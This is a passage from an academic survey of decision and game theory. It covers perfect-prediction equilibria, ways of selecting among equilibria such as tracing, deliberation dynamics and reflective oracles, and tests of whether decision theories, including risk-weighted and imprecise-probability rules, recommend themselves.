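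Their simplest example is a game of trust. Peter moves first and can decline to deal with Mary, in which case both get 0. If he trusts her, she can reciprocate, which gives each of them 1, or cheat, which gives her 2 and him −1. Backward induction predicts that Mary would cheat, so Peter declines. But suppose everyone foresaw that Peter would trust Mary and she would cheat. Peter would then have declined, so this could not be the outcome. That leaves him with 1 if he trusts her and 0 if he declines, so he trusts her and she reciprocates.

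The general procedure begins at the first move. The analyst discards any outcome that the player about to move could improve on for certain by taking another branch. If every remaining outcome on one branch is then better for that player than every remaining outcome on the others, she takes that branch. The analyst repeats both steps at the next move. In the Centipede game, the analyst discards the outcome in which Bob stops, because Ann would have foreseen it and stopped first. Continuing now gives Ann at least 8, so she continues, and so does Bob. Ann stops on her second turn, and each player gets 9.

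Fourny and colleagues prove that this procedure always leaves exactly one outcome, and that no other outcome is better for both players. The proof covers finite games without chance moves in which the players know all earlier moves and never value two outcomes equally. The remaining outcome need not be better for both players than the one backward induction gives.

Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, extends the idea to games in which players choose simultaneously, again without ties and with pure strategies only. The procedure removes every outcome that gives some player less than she could guarantee herself, and repeats this test on what remains. He gives this example:

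| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **Middle** | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The row player can guarantee herself 5 by choosing Bottom, and the column player can guarantee himself 3 by choosing Right. Only the outcomes worth (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6) give both players at least these amounts. Among these three, Top guarantees the row player 6 and Left guarantees the column player 8, so a second round leaves only (6, 8). Both players do better with (6, 8) than in the game's Nash equilibrium, which is worth (5, 6). But (6, 8) is not an equilibrium, because the row player could get 7 by switching to Bottom while the column player stayed with Left.

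In a symmetric game, any solution the procedure finds is the best outcome in which both players make the same choice. In the two-player version of the predictor coordination problem, both therefore choose A, once a small change to the payoffs has removed the tie between B's two outcomes. In other games, the procedure may eliminate every outcome. Suppose the separated friends prefer different gates. Their payoffs are (4, 3) if they meet at the north gate and (3, 4) if they meet at the south gate. If they miss each other, each gets 2 at his own favourite gate and 1 at the other's. The procedure first eliminates both ways of missing each other. Each friend can then guarantee himself 4 by going to his favourite gate. Since each meeting gives one friend only 3, the procedure eliminates both meetings too. Fourny proves that a solution is unique when one exists, but a theory based on this procedure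 would still give no solution in games like this one.

Most game theorists reject the transparency assumption for the same reason that causal theorists take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. When Mary chooses, Peter has already trusted her, and cheating gives her 2 rather than 1. She is like an agent who can see that both boxes are full. Fourny and colleagues reply that Peter's move can depend on hers without being caused by it. If she had been going to cheat, he would have foreseen it and declined.

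Evidential and functional theorists can accept this distinction, but it does not show that any particular pair of players is related in this way. The connection needs some basis, such as a shared program or a reliable forecast. Even the predictor in the original coordination problem does not meet the condition, because she is wrong 10% of the time. Fourny suggests that the assumption may suit machines that know one another's code. He also argues that players need only believe in their transparency, whether or not the belief is true. Knowing that players hold this belief is enough to predict what they will do, but adopting it is poor advice for Peter, because if Mary does not share it, he trusts her and ends up with −1.

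The equilibrium for games played in turns is also not a full plan, because it describes one path through the game and leaves open what a player should do off that path. In another of Fourny and colleagues' games, Peter first chooses between two branches, and Mary moves next in either case. In the solution, Peter takes the second branch. If he took the first by mistake, Mary would have to choose between two outcomes without guidance from the theory.

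## Reasoning one's way to a single equilibrium

The indirect argument for equilibrium shows that if a theory recommends one strategy to each player, those strategies must be best replies to each other. It does not determine which strategies the theory should recommend. The two-player version of the predictor coordination problem, for example, has three equilibria: both players choose A, both choose B, or each chooses A with probability 0.7. Several theorists have therefore looked for a way players could reason before the game to arrive at a single equilibrium.

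### Eductive and evolutive accounts

In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) remarked that he could easily name at least ten rival equilibrium notions, each with a serious claim to be the right one. He also distinguished two ways of understanding equilibrium, which Bicchieri summarises. On an *eductive* account, the game is a unique event, and the players deduce what to do from what they know about the game and each other. On an *evolutive* account, an equilibrium is a regularity that has emerged from experience, and the players are used to it and correctly expect others to follow it.

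Much eductive work has tried to refine Nash equilibrium by discarding equilibria that depend on unreasonable behaviour. In one equilibrium of Bicchieri's sale, for example, the buyer would refuse to pay $2 for something worth $3 to her, so the seller asks $1. In 1975 Reinhard Selten suggested imagining that each player has a tiny chance of using any strategy by mistake. If the seller might ask $2 by mistake, the buyer does better to accept, so this equilibrium disappears. Bicchieri objects that a departure from equilibrium may be a signal rather than a mistake, and that the players have no general theory for interpreting it. In any case, refinements of this kind don't help Ann and Bob settle on A or B. If Bob intends to choose B and has a small chance of choosing A by mistake, B is still Ann's best reply, and the same holds with A and B reversed.

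Binmore (1988) doubted that perfectly rational players could reach a solution by modelling each other. In the second part of his paper, he explored modelling rational players as Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited time and memory. If each machine receives a full description of the other before play, it can find out what the other does by running the other's program. But as the encyclopedia article *Game Theory* explains, if each machine tries to calculate the other's choice before making its own, neither calculation ever ends. Binmore concluded that no machine can predict its opponents perfectly while also taking part in the game, and that perfect rationality is in this sense unattainable.

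To analyse such a game, a theorist also has to decide what counts as the choice of a machine that never finishes. Suppose Ann's and Bob's machines each try to predict the other's choice and match it, because matching is always the best reply in the coordination game. Each has to predict the other first, so neither finishes. If a machine that never finishes counts as choosing B, both choose B, and if it counts as choosing A, both choose A. In either case, neither could have done better against the other. The theorist's decision therefore determines which equilibrium they reach, although neither machine reasoned its way to it.

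*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the endless calculation by giving the machines a hypothetical aid called a *reflective oracle*. The oracle answers questions about whether a machine outputs 1 with a probability above some number, even if that machine consults the same oracle. It must answer correctly when the probability is above or below the number, but it may answer at random when the two are equal. Random answers prevent a paradox when, for example, a machine asks whether it is more than 50% likely to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle says yes half the time and no otherwise, the machine outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 50%, so either answer is allowed.

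Fallenstein and colleagues prove that causal reasoners who consult such an oracle about their best choice will play a Nash equilibrium. They also prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the players to it. In the coordination game, each player in effect asks whether A is worth more than B. If the oracle answers yes to both players, they both choose A, and if it answers no to both, they both choose B. In either case, their choices make the oracle's answers correct. The players can predict each other only because they share an oracle, and whether they choose A or B depends on which oracle they share.

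### Deliberation dynamics

An agent could also decide gradually. In Skyrms's model of deliberation, the agent starts with a credence, or degree of belief, that it will choose each option. It calculates what each option is worth and becomes a little more confident that it will choose an option that looks better than its present state of indecision. Because its choice is evidence about the world, this shift changes what the options seem to be worth, so the agent recalculates and shifts again. It stops when its beliefs give it no reason to shift further.

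In the single-agent predictor coordination problem, let *x* be the agent's credence that it will choose A. Then U(A) = 1 + 8*x* and U(B) = 7, which are equal at the threshold of 0.75 found earlier. Deliberation therefore ends at A if the agent starts above 0.75 and at B if it starts below. An agent that starts at exactly 0.75 has no reason to change its credence, but any small change would lead it to A or B.

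One of Skyrms's update rules uses a function that Nash introduced to prove that equilibria exist. If B is worth *d* more than indecision, the agent divides *x*, its credence that it will choose A, by 1 + *d* and moves the rest to B. An agent that starts at *x* = 0.5 values A at 5, B at 7 and indecision at 6, so *d* is 1 and *x* falls to 0.25. At the next step A is worth 3, indecision is still worth 6, and *x* falls to 0.125. The agent becomes increasingly certain that it will choose B. An agent that starts at *x* = 0.8 values A at 7.4 and indecision at 7.32, so the corresponding rule for A raises *x* to about 0.81, and *x* keeps rising with further steps.

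The method works better when it reaches the same result from every starting point. In a case that Andy Egan published in 2007, a man can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, because he would die too. Not pressing it is worth 0. He thinks he is 90% likely to be a psychopath if he presses and certainly not one if he doesn't. If his credence that he will press is *y*, pressing is worth 10 − 99*y*. This is positive when *y* is below 10/99 and negative when it is above, so gradual deliberation leads him to a credence of about 0.10 wherever he begins, though it leaves him undecided.

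James Joyce defends this kind of deliberation by arguing that an agent should act only on beliefs that take into account all the relevant evidence freely available to it, including evidence about its own choice. The man with the button should therefore not press it just because his first calculation favours pressing. Once he reaches a credence of 10/99, the two acts are equally good given his beliefs, and Joyce allows him to do either. Joyce's argument is a good reason to keep deliberating until one's beliefs settle. But in the predictor coordination problem, they can settle at either of two equilibria, and the evidence that supports A at the end exists only because the agent was already inclined towards A.

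Schwarz likes the general picture but questions the update rule. Under this rule, an agent that discovers that A has the higher expected utility should become very slightly more confident that it will choose A, but it is unclear why the discovery supports exactly that much confidence. Skyrms tentatively uses a standard method for revising beliefs on uncertain evidence, but Schwarz thinks it gives implausible results in some cases, including one involving the absent-minded driver.

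Schwarz also points out that gradual deliberation can end at the worse of two equilibria, even if the agent starts out indifferent among its options. In the predictor coordination problem, an agent that starts at *x* = 0.5 ends at B, where it expects 7, rather than at A, where it would expect 9. An agent that compared the equilibria and went straight to the best one would do better. Schwarz isn't sure how much weight to give such cases, because going straight to the best equilibrium does not seem to be a response to evidence.

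Frank Arntzenius builds that leap into his *deliberational decision theory*. He argues that at least one equilibrium exists if there are finitely many options and states and a small change in the agent's beliefs never causes a jump in its updated beliefs. He interprets a mixed decision as the agent's credences in its acts at the end of deliberation. The theory therefore evaluates those credences rather than the acts themselves, which he admits is odd. He then drops the requirement that the agent go through a process, since an ideally rational agent would never have had the wrong credences. The agent must only be in an equilibrium such that no other equilibrium has a higher utility.

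In the predictor coordination problem, the equilibria at *x* = 0 and *x* = 0.75 are worth 7 and the one at *x* = 1 is worth 9, so the agent should be certain that it will choose A. This verdict is definite because of the last condition, which is not part of the theory of deliberation. A ratificationist could add the same rule to pick the option worth most if chosen, and the rule overrides deliberation for every agent that starts below *x* = 0.75.

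Skyrms also applied his model to games. If all the players start with the same credences about everyone's choices, treat those choices as independent, and know each other's update rules, their joint deliberation can settle only at a Nash equilibrium. Each player can then follow the others' reasoning as it unfolds, and if they reach an equilibrium, they all reach the same one. But the players' reasoning was meant to produce this agreement, and much of it comes from the assumptions instead.

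Which equilibrium the players reach can even depend on how quickly each of them adjusts, though adjusting faster does not make a player more rational. Suppose both players initially think that Ann is 80% likely to choose A and Bob 60%. In the two-player game, A is the better choice only against someone who is more than 70% likely to choose it, so Ann begins to lean towards B and Bob towards A. If Bob adjusts faster, his probability of choosing A rises above 70% before Ann's falls below it. She then turns back, and both end at A. If Ann adjusts faster, her probability falls below 70% first, and both end at B.

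### The tracing procedure and two kinds of dominance

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out to select exactly one equilibrium in every finite game. If they succeeded, game theorists would have the definite theory that the indirect argument assumes. One of their main tools was the *tracing procedure*, which Harsanyi had published in 1975.

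The procedure starts with a common prior, a set of probabilities for each player's strategies that all the players share. It then moves gradually from this prior to the actual game. At stage *t*, which runs from 0 to 1, a player evaluates a strategy *s* as

(1 − t) × (value of *s* against the prior) + t × (value of *s* against the opponent's strategy at this stage).

At *t* = 0, each player chooses a best reply to the prior. As *t* increases, she gives more weight to what the other player would choose by reasoning in the same way. Each value of *t* defines a game, and an analyst follows a continuous path of equilibria through these games from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1. At *t* = 1 the prior no longer counts, so the path ends at an equilibrium of the original game. There is usually only one such path, and Harsanyi gave a modified procedure for the exceptions.

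Harsanyi and Selten also explained where the prior comes from when players compare two equilibria. In the two-player version of the predictor coordination problem, choosing A yields 10 if the other player also chooses A and nothing if the other player chooses B, while choosing B always yields 7. Suppose Bob thinks Ann will choose A with probability *z*. He will choose A if *z* is above 0.7. Ann does not know *z*, so she treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely and concludes that Bob has a 0.3 chance of choosing A. Bob reasons the same way about her, so the prior assigns each player a 0.3 probability of choosing A.

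Against this prior, A is worth 3 and B is worth 7, so both players start at B. If each expects the other to choose B, A is worth 3(1 − *t*) at later stages, while B is still worth 7. The path therefore stays at B until the end. Once *t* reaches 4/7, both players choosing A is also an equilibrium, because A is worth 3(1 − *t*) + 10*t*, which is at least 7, to a player who expects the other to choose A. But no continuous path leads to that equilibrium from the starting point.

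Tracing can make a difference when the prior is not the same for both players. Suppose the prior chance of choosing A is 0.8 for Bob and 0.3 for Ann. At first Ann chooses A, which is worth 8 to her, and Bob chooses B. As *t* increases, Ann gives more weight to Bob's present choice of B. When *t* passes 1/8, A becomes worth less than 7 to her, so she switches to B and the path ends there. If the prior chance that Ann chooses A is instead 0.69, Bob switches first, when *t* is about 0.03, and the path ends at A.

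In the symmetric case, the prior determines the answer. Tracing ends at A if the prior gives A a probability above 0.7, and at B if the probability is lower. Ann could reasonably assume something other than an even spread from 0 to 1. For example, if she thinks that *z*, the probability Bob gives to her choosing A, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.6 to 1, the prior for A is 0.75 and tracing ends at A. The procedure still leaves a choice open, but between priors instead of strategies, and the only argument for an even spread is that the players have no better information.

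Harsanyi and Selten used this kind of reasoning to define *risk dominance*. In a two-player game with two strategies each, we multiply together what each player would lose by departing alone from an equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product risk dominates the other. Each player would lose 3 by departing alone from A and 7 by departing alone from B, so the products are 9 and 49, and B risk dominates A. But A is *payoff dominant*, which means it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. Philosophers face the same conflict when they decide whether to rank ratifiable options by their value if chosen or by their margin over the alternatives.

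Payoff dominance can depend on payments that have no bearing on either player's choice. Suppose each player receives an extra 5 whenever the other chooses B. Each player now gets 12 if both choose B and still gets 10 if both choose A, so B is now payoff dominant. A player who chooses A against B also receives the extra payment, and gets 5 rather than nothing. Because the payment depends only on what the other player does, the difference in expected value between Ann's two options is the same as before, whatever she believes about Bob. B is still risk dominant, as it was without the payment.

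Harsanyi and Selten nevertheless gave payoff dominance priority, so their full theory selects A in the original game, overriding the result of tracing. They reasoned that choosing A is risky only if the players are uncertain about each other. If both are perfectly rational and prefer the outcome of A, they should be able to trust each other to choose it. Harsanyi and Selten acknowledged that this argument appeals to collective rationality, meaning what is reasonable for the players as a group. Risk dominance is based on what is reasonable for each player individually.

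Ann can't derive that trust from individual rationality alone, just as the players with the red and white keys couldn't rely on each other to press white. The encyclopedia article suggests that talking before the game might help, since the players could reassure each other that choosing A is not very risky. But Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that such assurances may convey nothing. Suppose we change the game so that B pays 8 when the other player chooses A. Ann now wants Bob to choose A whatever she plans to do, since his choosing A raises her payoff from 0 to 10 if she chooses A and from 7 to 8 if she chooses B. She would therefore promise to choose A even if she intended B, so Bob learns nothing from the promise. In the original game, she would have nothing to lose by making it.

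In 1995 Harsanyi published a new theory that dropped payoff dominance and relied on a form of risk dominance, because he now wanted the selection to rest entirely on individual incentives. The theory measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, then estimates how likely each equilibrium is to emerge. A benefit to both players counts in an equilibrium's favour only if it gives each of them such an incentive. This makes the theory more consistent, but it also means that perfectly rational players can get 7 each in this game when they could have had 10, the outcome his 1988 theory selects.

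### Narrowing the range of beliefs

Roger Guesnerie, who introduced *eductive stability* in 1992, examined whether players can reach an equilibrium without a common prior or an initial inclination. He studied markets in which producers must predict a price that depends on all their predictions. An equilibrium is eductively stable if common knowledge of the market and of everyone's rationality is enough to rule out every other outcome.

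Suppose many farmers decide how much wheat to plant before they know its price. Together they will supply *q* units if they expect a price of *q* on average, and customers will buy 12 − 2*p* units at a price of *p*. Supply equals demand when

p = (12 − q)/2.

If everyone expects a price of 4, the price will be 4, so 4 is the equilibrium price. The question is whether a farmer could work out that everyone will expect it.

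She can begin with the fact that the price cannot be below 0, and that nobody will buy wheat at 6 or more. All the farmers know this, so their expectations must lie between 0 and 6. If they all expected 6, the price would be 3, and if they all expected 0, it would be 6, so the price must lie between 3 and 6. If every farmer knows that the others have reached this conclusion, nobody expects less than 3, so the price cannot be above 4.5. If they all know this too, nobody expects more than 4.5, so the price cannot be below 3.75. Further steps of the same kind narrow the range towards 4.

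Now suppose the farmers respond more strongly to the price they expect, supplying 2*q* units, while customers respond less strongly and buy 12 − *p*. The price is then

p = 12 − 2q,

or 0 if this is negative. The equilibrium is again 4, and it is the only one. But prices from 0 to 12 are possible at the start, and every one of them remains possible, because an expectation of 0 leads to a price of 12 and an expectation of 6 leads to a price of 0. Even if everyone somehow knew that the price would be between 3.9 and 4.1, the farmers' responses could lead to any price between 3.8 and 4.2. In the first market, an error in expectations produces a price error half as large, while in the second it produces one twice as large. A unique equilibrium is therefore not always one that players can reach by reasoning.

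This procedure needs no starting point within the possible range, no common prior and no speed of adjustment. In the first market, it does remove the open choice. It still requires common knowledge of rationality, as does the elimination that leaves only rationalizable strategies, and here the supply and demand curves must also be common knowledge. Each step halves the range, so narrowing it to less than a hundredth of a unit takes ten steps.

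In the coordination game, the procedure eliminates nothing, because both strategies are rationalizable. If the players have common knowledge that each is more than 70% likely to choose A, they can deduce that both will choose A, and if the probability is below 70%, that both will choose B. Each equilibrium is therefore stable once beliefs are close enough to it, but this doesn't determine which beliefs the players should start with. Guesnerie's test is stricter than the tracing procedure, since it selects an equilibrium only when common knowledge leaves no other possibility.

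### Selection through repeated play

On an evolutive account, a population can reach an equilibrium without anyone deducing it. In the simplest models, which come from biology, players are born with a strategy rather than choosing one. They meet at random, and those who earn higher payoffs leave more offspring with the same strategy. If a fraction *x* of the population plays A in the coordination game, A earns 10*x* on average and B earns 7, so A spreads if *x* is above 0.7 and B spreads if it is below. Both strategies are *evolutionarily stable*, meaning that when everyone plays one of them, a small group of mutants playing the other would earn less and die out. The outcome depends on the initial mix of strategies in the population, much as the outcome of deliberation depends on the agent's initial credence.

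Random changes can remove this dependence in the very long run. In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob showed this for players who usually adopt the strategy that does best against the current population but occasionally switch at random. Random switches have to affect a little over 30% of the players to move a population from A to B, but over 70% to move it from B to A, which is far less likely. If random switches are rare, the population spends nearly all its time at B, the risk-dominant equilibrium. But the wait may be enormous in a large population, and James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that the result also depends on how often players switch at random in each state of the population. If they switch away from B much more often than from A, the population can spend most of its time at A.

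Players can also reason carefully while learning from experience. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) studies players who begin with beliefs about each other's strategies and update them as the game goes on. For this to work, a player's beliefs must contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give some probability to what the others actually do. This is hard to arrange because the others are also learning and responding to that player. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to define a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy as well as best responses to reasonable beliefs about the class.

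They prove that players with such beliefs in an infinitely repeated game will eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. They extend the result to games whose rules the players do not know at first, provided the players use a suitable randomised learning method. These theorems show how players come to predict each other, but they do not single out one equilibrium. In the repeated coordination game, players can continue with either A or B, depending on which they all expected at the start.

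Past play gives a player the evidence she lacked when she knew only that her opponent was rational. If Ann lives in a town where nearly everyone chooses A, she has good reason to expect A from Bob and to choose it herself. In another town, where nearly everyone chooses B, the same reasoning leads her to choose B. She can make either choice without a theory that ranks the two equilibria, but she has no basis for choosing if she meets a stranger from the other town.

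## Asking each theory which way of choosing it recommends

When Ann meets a stranger from another town, her theory does not settle whether she should choose A or B. But an agent can decide how it will choose before it knows which problem it will face. A decision theory ought to apply to that decision too, and it may then rule out ways of choosing that it seemed to leave open.

### Picking strategies and what they are worth

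Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, turn this idea into a test. A *picking strategy* is a function that selects one available option from every decision problem the agent might face. Its utility in a given problem and state is the utility, in that state, of the option it selects. If *s*(D) is the option that strategy *s* selects in problem D, the strategy's expected utility is

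U(s) = Σ µ(D) · P(K) · u(s(D), K), summed over the problems *D* and the states *K*,

where µ(D) is the agent's probability of facing D. The formula assumes that neither the problem nor the agent's choice is evidence about the state. Someone might compare picking strategies when leaving instructions for a stockbroker without knowing which shares will be on offer.

A strategy fits a theory if it never selects an option the theory forbids. A theory is *self-recommending* if it permits at least one strategy that fits it, and strongly self-undermining if it forbids all of them. If it permits some and forbids others, it is only weakly self-undermining, which can happen only if the theory sometimes permits more than one option.

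Pettigrew and his co-authors argue that no strongly self-undermining theory can be correct. Such a theory implies that it is irrational for anyone to choose as it recommends. If the theory were correct, that would be true, but surely it can't be irrational to choose as the correct theory recommends. The usual excuses, that a theory is too demanding or too easy to misapply, don't work here because the test assumes that neither is a problem. They compare such a theory to David Lewis's imagined consumer magazine, which rates a rival magazine as the best buy and itself as unacceptable.

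*On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023), an earlier draft, gives a different argument for this test. A decision theory is a tool, and a tool that works badly in one situation may make up for it in others. Philosophers often criticise a theory by describing a sequence of choices in which its followers are certain to lose money, but one such sequence is not enough to show that the theory is a bad one. We also have to weigh its good performance in some situations against its bad performance in others. Decision theories are meant for this kind of weighing, so to avoid begging the question we should use the theory under examination to do it.

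Expected utility theory recommends its own way of choosing, at least in Savage's version, in which the states are independent of the agent's acts. A strategy that fits the theory selects an option with the highest expected utility in each problem. The strategy's value is the average of these expected utilities, weighted by how likely the agent is to face each problem, so no other strategy can have a higher value. In Pettigrew's example, a patient with one of two illnesses values one medicine at 5.4 and another at 6. If she has a one-in-ten chance of facing this choice, a strategy that selects the worse medicine loses 0.06 on average and can't make up the loss in other problems.

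### Attitudes to risk

Many people would rather have £1 million for certain than a gamble with a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. Maurice Allais pointed out in 1953 that an expected utility maximiser cannot have both preferences, whatever its utilities are. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows both. It starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by *r*(x), where *x* is the chance of getting at least that improvement and the function *r* represents the agent's attitude to risk. For example, if *r*(x) = x², a fair coin toss for 3 units of utility or nothing is worth 0.5² × 3 = 0.75, so the agent would prefer 1 unit for certain.

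Suppose this agent assigns utility 0 to getting nothing, 1 to £1 million and 2 to £5 million. These utilities give it both of Allais's preferences. It can take £1 million (Safe) or a 10/11 chance of £5 million (Risky). Safe is worth 1 and Risky is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so the agent should choose Risky.

Now suppose it has only an 11% chance of being given this choice, and will otherwise simply receive £1 million. A strategy of choosing Safe is worth 1. A strategy of choosing Risky gives a 99% chance of at least 1 and a 10% chance of 2, so it is worth

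0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901.

The agent should therefore tell its stockbroker to choose Safe, although it would choose Risky itself. Applied beforehand, the theory forbids the only strategy that follows its recommendation when the choice arrives. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose Risky whether instructing the stockbroker or choosing for itself, since Risky has an expected utility of about 1.82 when the choice arrives and the strategy of choosing it has an expected utility of 1.09 beforehand.

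A defender of the theory could reply that it applies only to ordinary choices, not to choices among strategies. But the decision about the stockbroker has the same probabilities and utilities as an ordinary gamble, and the theory's recommendations are supposed to depend only on those. The defender could also let the agent revise its probabilities in an unusual way when it learns which problem it faces, but Pettigrew and colleagues regard this as a serious drawback.

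Her best reply is that someone chose the example's 11% chance in order to cause trouble. Pettigrew and his co-authors checked a range of cases in which the agent expects to choose between two options whose utilities are uncertain, though they have no general theorem. For each risk function they tried, of the form *r*(x) = x^k with *k* between 0.5 and 2 but not equal to 1, the theory recommended a slightly different risk function over its own. The recommended function need not be that of expected utility theory. In Pettigrew's earlier calculations, an agent with *k* = 2 did better by its own standard with any *k* between about 1.2 and 2, but not with *k* = 1.

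In other cases a cautious agent endorses its own caution. A lecture handout from the University of Oxford describes an agent with *r*(x) = x³. This agent values an even chance of winning 2 or losing 1 at −1 + 1/8 × 3 = −0.625, so it refuses the gamble. This habit leaves the agent open to exploitation in one sequence of gambles. But when the agent also considers a sequence in which both gambles depend on the same event, it prefers always refusing to any other combination it could carry out. The result of the test therefore depends on which problems the agent expects to face.

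### Imprecise probabilities and Elga's bets

Bradley's committee of probability functions can again represent an agent without precise probabilities. Three rules for such agents are prominent. *Γ-maximin* selects the option whose lowest expected value across the committee is highest. *E-admissibility* permits an option if at least one member ranks it first or ties it for first. *Maximality*, discussed earlier with the die and coin bets, forbids an option only if every member prefers the same alternative to it.

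Γ-maximin can be self-undermining in the strong sense. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent will face one of two choices, with equal probability, about a ball drawn from the urn.

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First choice: bet on red** | £10 | £0 | £0 |
| **First choice: bet on black** | £1 | £11 | £1 |
| **Second choice: bet against black** | £11 | £1 | £11 |
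| **Second choice: bet against red** | £0 | £10 | £10 |

Between a bet on red and a bet on black, Γ-maximin selects the bet on red, which is worth £3.33, because the bet on black could be worth as little as £1. Between the bets against each colour, it selects the bet against red, which is worth £6.67, because the bet against black could be worth as little as £4.33. Before the agent knows which choice it will face, the strategy of taking the red bet in either case is worth an average of £5 whatever colour comes up, while taking the black bet in either case is worth £6. The black strategy is therefore the only one Γ-maximin recommends in advance, but it forbids both black bets once the agent knows which choice it faces.

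E-admissibility and Maximality avoid this result, because a committee member's favourite strategy fits these rules and is permitted by them. But they can forbid some other ways of picking among the options they permit. Two bets that Adam Elga described in 2010 show why. Chandler examines them in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*.

One bet is on a proposition H and the other is against it. Each gains 15 if won and loses 10 if lost. Suppose the committee's probabilities for H range from 0.2 to 0.8. For a member with probability *h*, the bet against H is worth 15 − 25*h* and the bet on H is worth 25*h* − 10. A member with *h* = 0.8 would refuse the bet against H, and a member with *h* = 0.2 would refuse the bet on H, because the refused bet is worth −5 to each of them. Both rules therefore permit refusing either bet when it is considered separately. But an agent that is offered the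 bets in turn and refuses both gets nothing, whereas accepting both would have guaranteed it 5.

No committee member would refuse both bets. The bet against H is favourable whenever *h* is below 0.6, and the bet on H is favourable whenever *h* is above 0.4, so at least one of them is favourable whatever the value of *h*. An agent can refuse both only by following one member on the first offer and a different member on the second.

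The same problem appears when the agent will receive only one of the offers, each equally likely, and must decide in advance how to respond. The table gives the average value of five strategies.

| Picking strategy | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Accept whichever bet comes | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Accept only the bet against H | −5 | 7.5 |
| Accept only the bet on H | 7.5 | −5 |
| Refuse whichever bet comes | 0 | 0 |
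| Toss a coin to decide whether to accept | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Members with *h* below 0.4 prefer to accept only the bet against H, and those with *h* above 0.6 prefer to accept only the bet on H. Those in between prefer to accept whichever bet is offered. No member's top choice is to refuse both bets or toss a coin, so E-admissibility forbids these strategies. Maximality also forbids them, because every member would rather accept whichever bet is offered. Yet once either bet is offered, both rules permit the agent to accept or refuse it.

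The agent could instead draw a committee member by lot and follow its probabilities. If the draw is between a member with *h* = 0.3 and one with *h* = 0.7, the agent is as likely to accept only the bet against H as only the bet on H. Before the draw, this is worth 1.25 whether or not H is true, which is no better than tossing a coin after the offer. An agent that doesn't know how it will pick, but has precise probabilities for what it will do, is in the same position.

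A 2022 blog post, *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities*, reported that all the main rules for imprecise probabilities rank expected utility theory above themselves. In its example, the probability of one of two states lies between 0.3 and 0.4, and every rule ranks maximising expected utility with a probability of 0.35 above itself. The post assumed that the agent picks at random among permitted options, which the rules don't require. Pettigrew's 2023 draft still rejected E-admissibility and Maximality outright. The 2025 paper concludes instead that these rules forbid some of the strategies that comply with them, often including random picking, and permit others.

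Pettigrew and colleagues prove versions of this for a broad class of cases. For E-admissibility, if every member treats which problem the agent faces as independent of the state, the permitted strategies are exactly those that are almost certain to maximise expected utility for a single member. Their general result for Maximality also requires precise probabilities for which problem will arise and zero probability of ties. Without such conditions, Maximality may forbid very little. In Elga's case, suppose the agent thinks the bet against H is more than twice as likely to come as the bet on H, and cannot randomise. The member with *h* = 0.8 then prefers refusing whichever bet comes to accepting whichever comes. Maximality therefore permits refusing both, because there is no other fixed strategy that every member prefers.

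These results require a kind of coordination that some philosophers may find odd, because the agent receives only one offer, yet its response must depend on what it would have done with the other. An observer who sees it refuse the bet on H cannot tell whether it was following a permitted strategy or a forbidden one. Pettigrew and his co-authors acknowledge this doubt, and they also ask how an agent that coordinates in this way differs from one that adopts a precise probability when its evidence allows several. The two seem to differ mainly in their attitudes. The coordinating agent still regards accepting and refusing as incomparable, although it picks as if it had settled on a probability for H.

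Elga drew the stronger conclusion from the two bets that rational probabilities must be precise. He proposed that a rational agent who knows both offers are coming, and whose beliefs about H do not change, will accept at least one. He argued that only agents with precise probabilities can meet this requirement.

Chandler replies that Elga's reasoning covers only E-admissibility, one of the more permissive rules, and not stricter ones such as Γ-maximin. Elga also calculates the value of the first bet as if no second bet were coming, but an agent that has been told about both should take account of what it will do with the second. Because the payoffs are additive, this correction matters only if accepting the first bet changes how the agent will respond to the second, but Elga still needs to rule out that possibility.

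Chandler also points out that Elga gives no independent argument for his requirement and relies on readers sharing his reaction to the case. A slightly weaker requirement is compatible with at least one rule for imprecise probabilities, though it still excludes the most permissive rules. Anyone who wants to reject imprecise probabilities altogether must therefore defend the stronger requirement. Refusing a sure 5 does look like a mistake, but the mistake is in the combination of choices, and an agent can avoid it by coordinating those choices without giving up its imprecise beliefs.

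*A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* offers another way to locate the mistake. It proposes that an option is neither definitely permissible nor definitely impermissible when some members permit it and others forbid it. Refusing the first of Elga's bets has this status, and so does refusing the second. But every member forbids at least one of the refusals, so an agent that refuses both has definitely made a mistake, though it is indeterminate which refusal was the mistake. This describes the case well, but the agent still has to decide which bet to accept, and so again faces Bales's question about how to act when permissibility is indeterminate.

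### The successor that causal theory recommends

In Newcomb's problem, unlike the cases so far, choosing a picking strategy can affect the problems the agent will face, because the predictor responds to how the agent is disposed to choose. Pettigrew left the causal and evidential versions of expected utility theory for future work.

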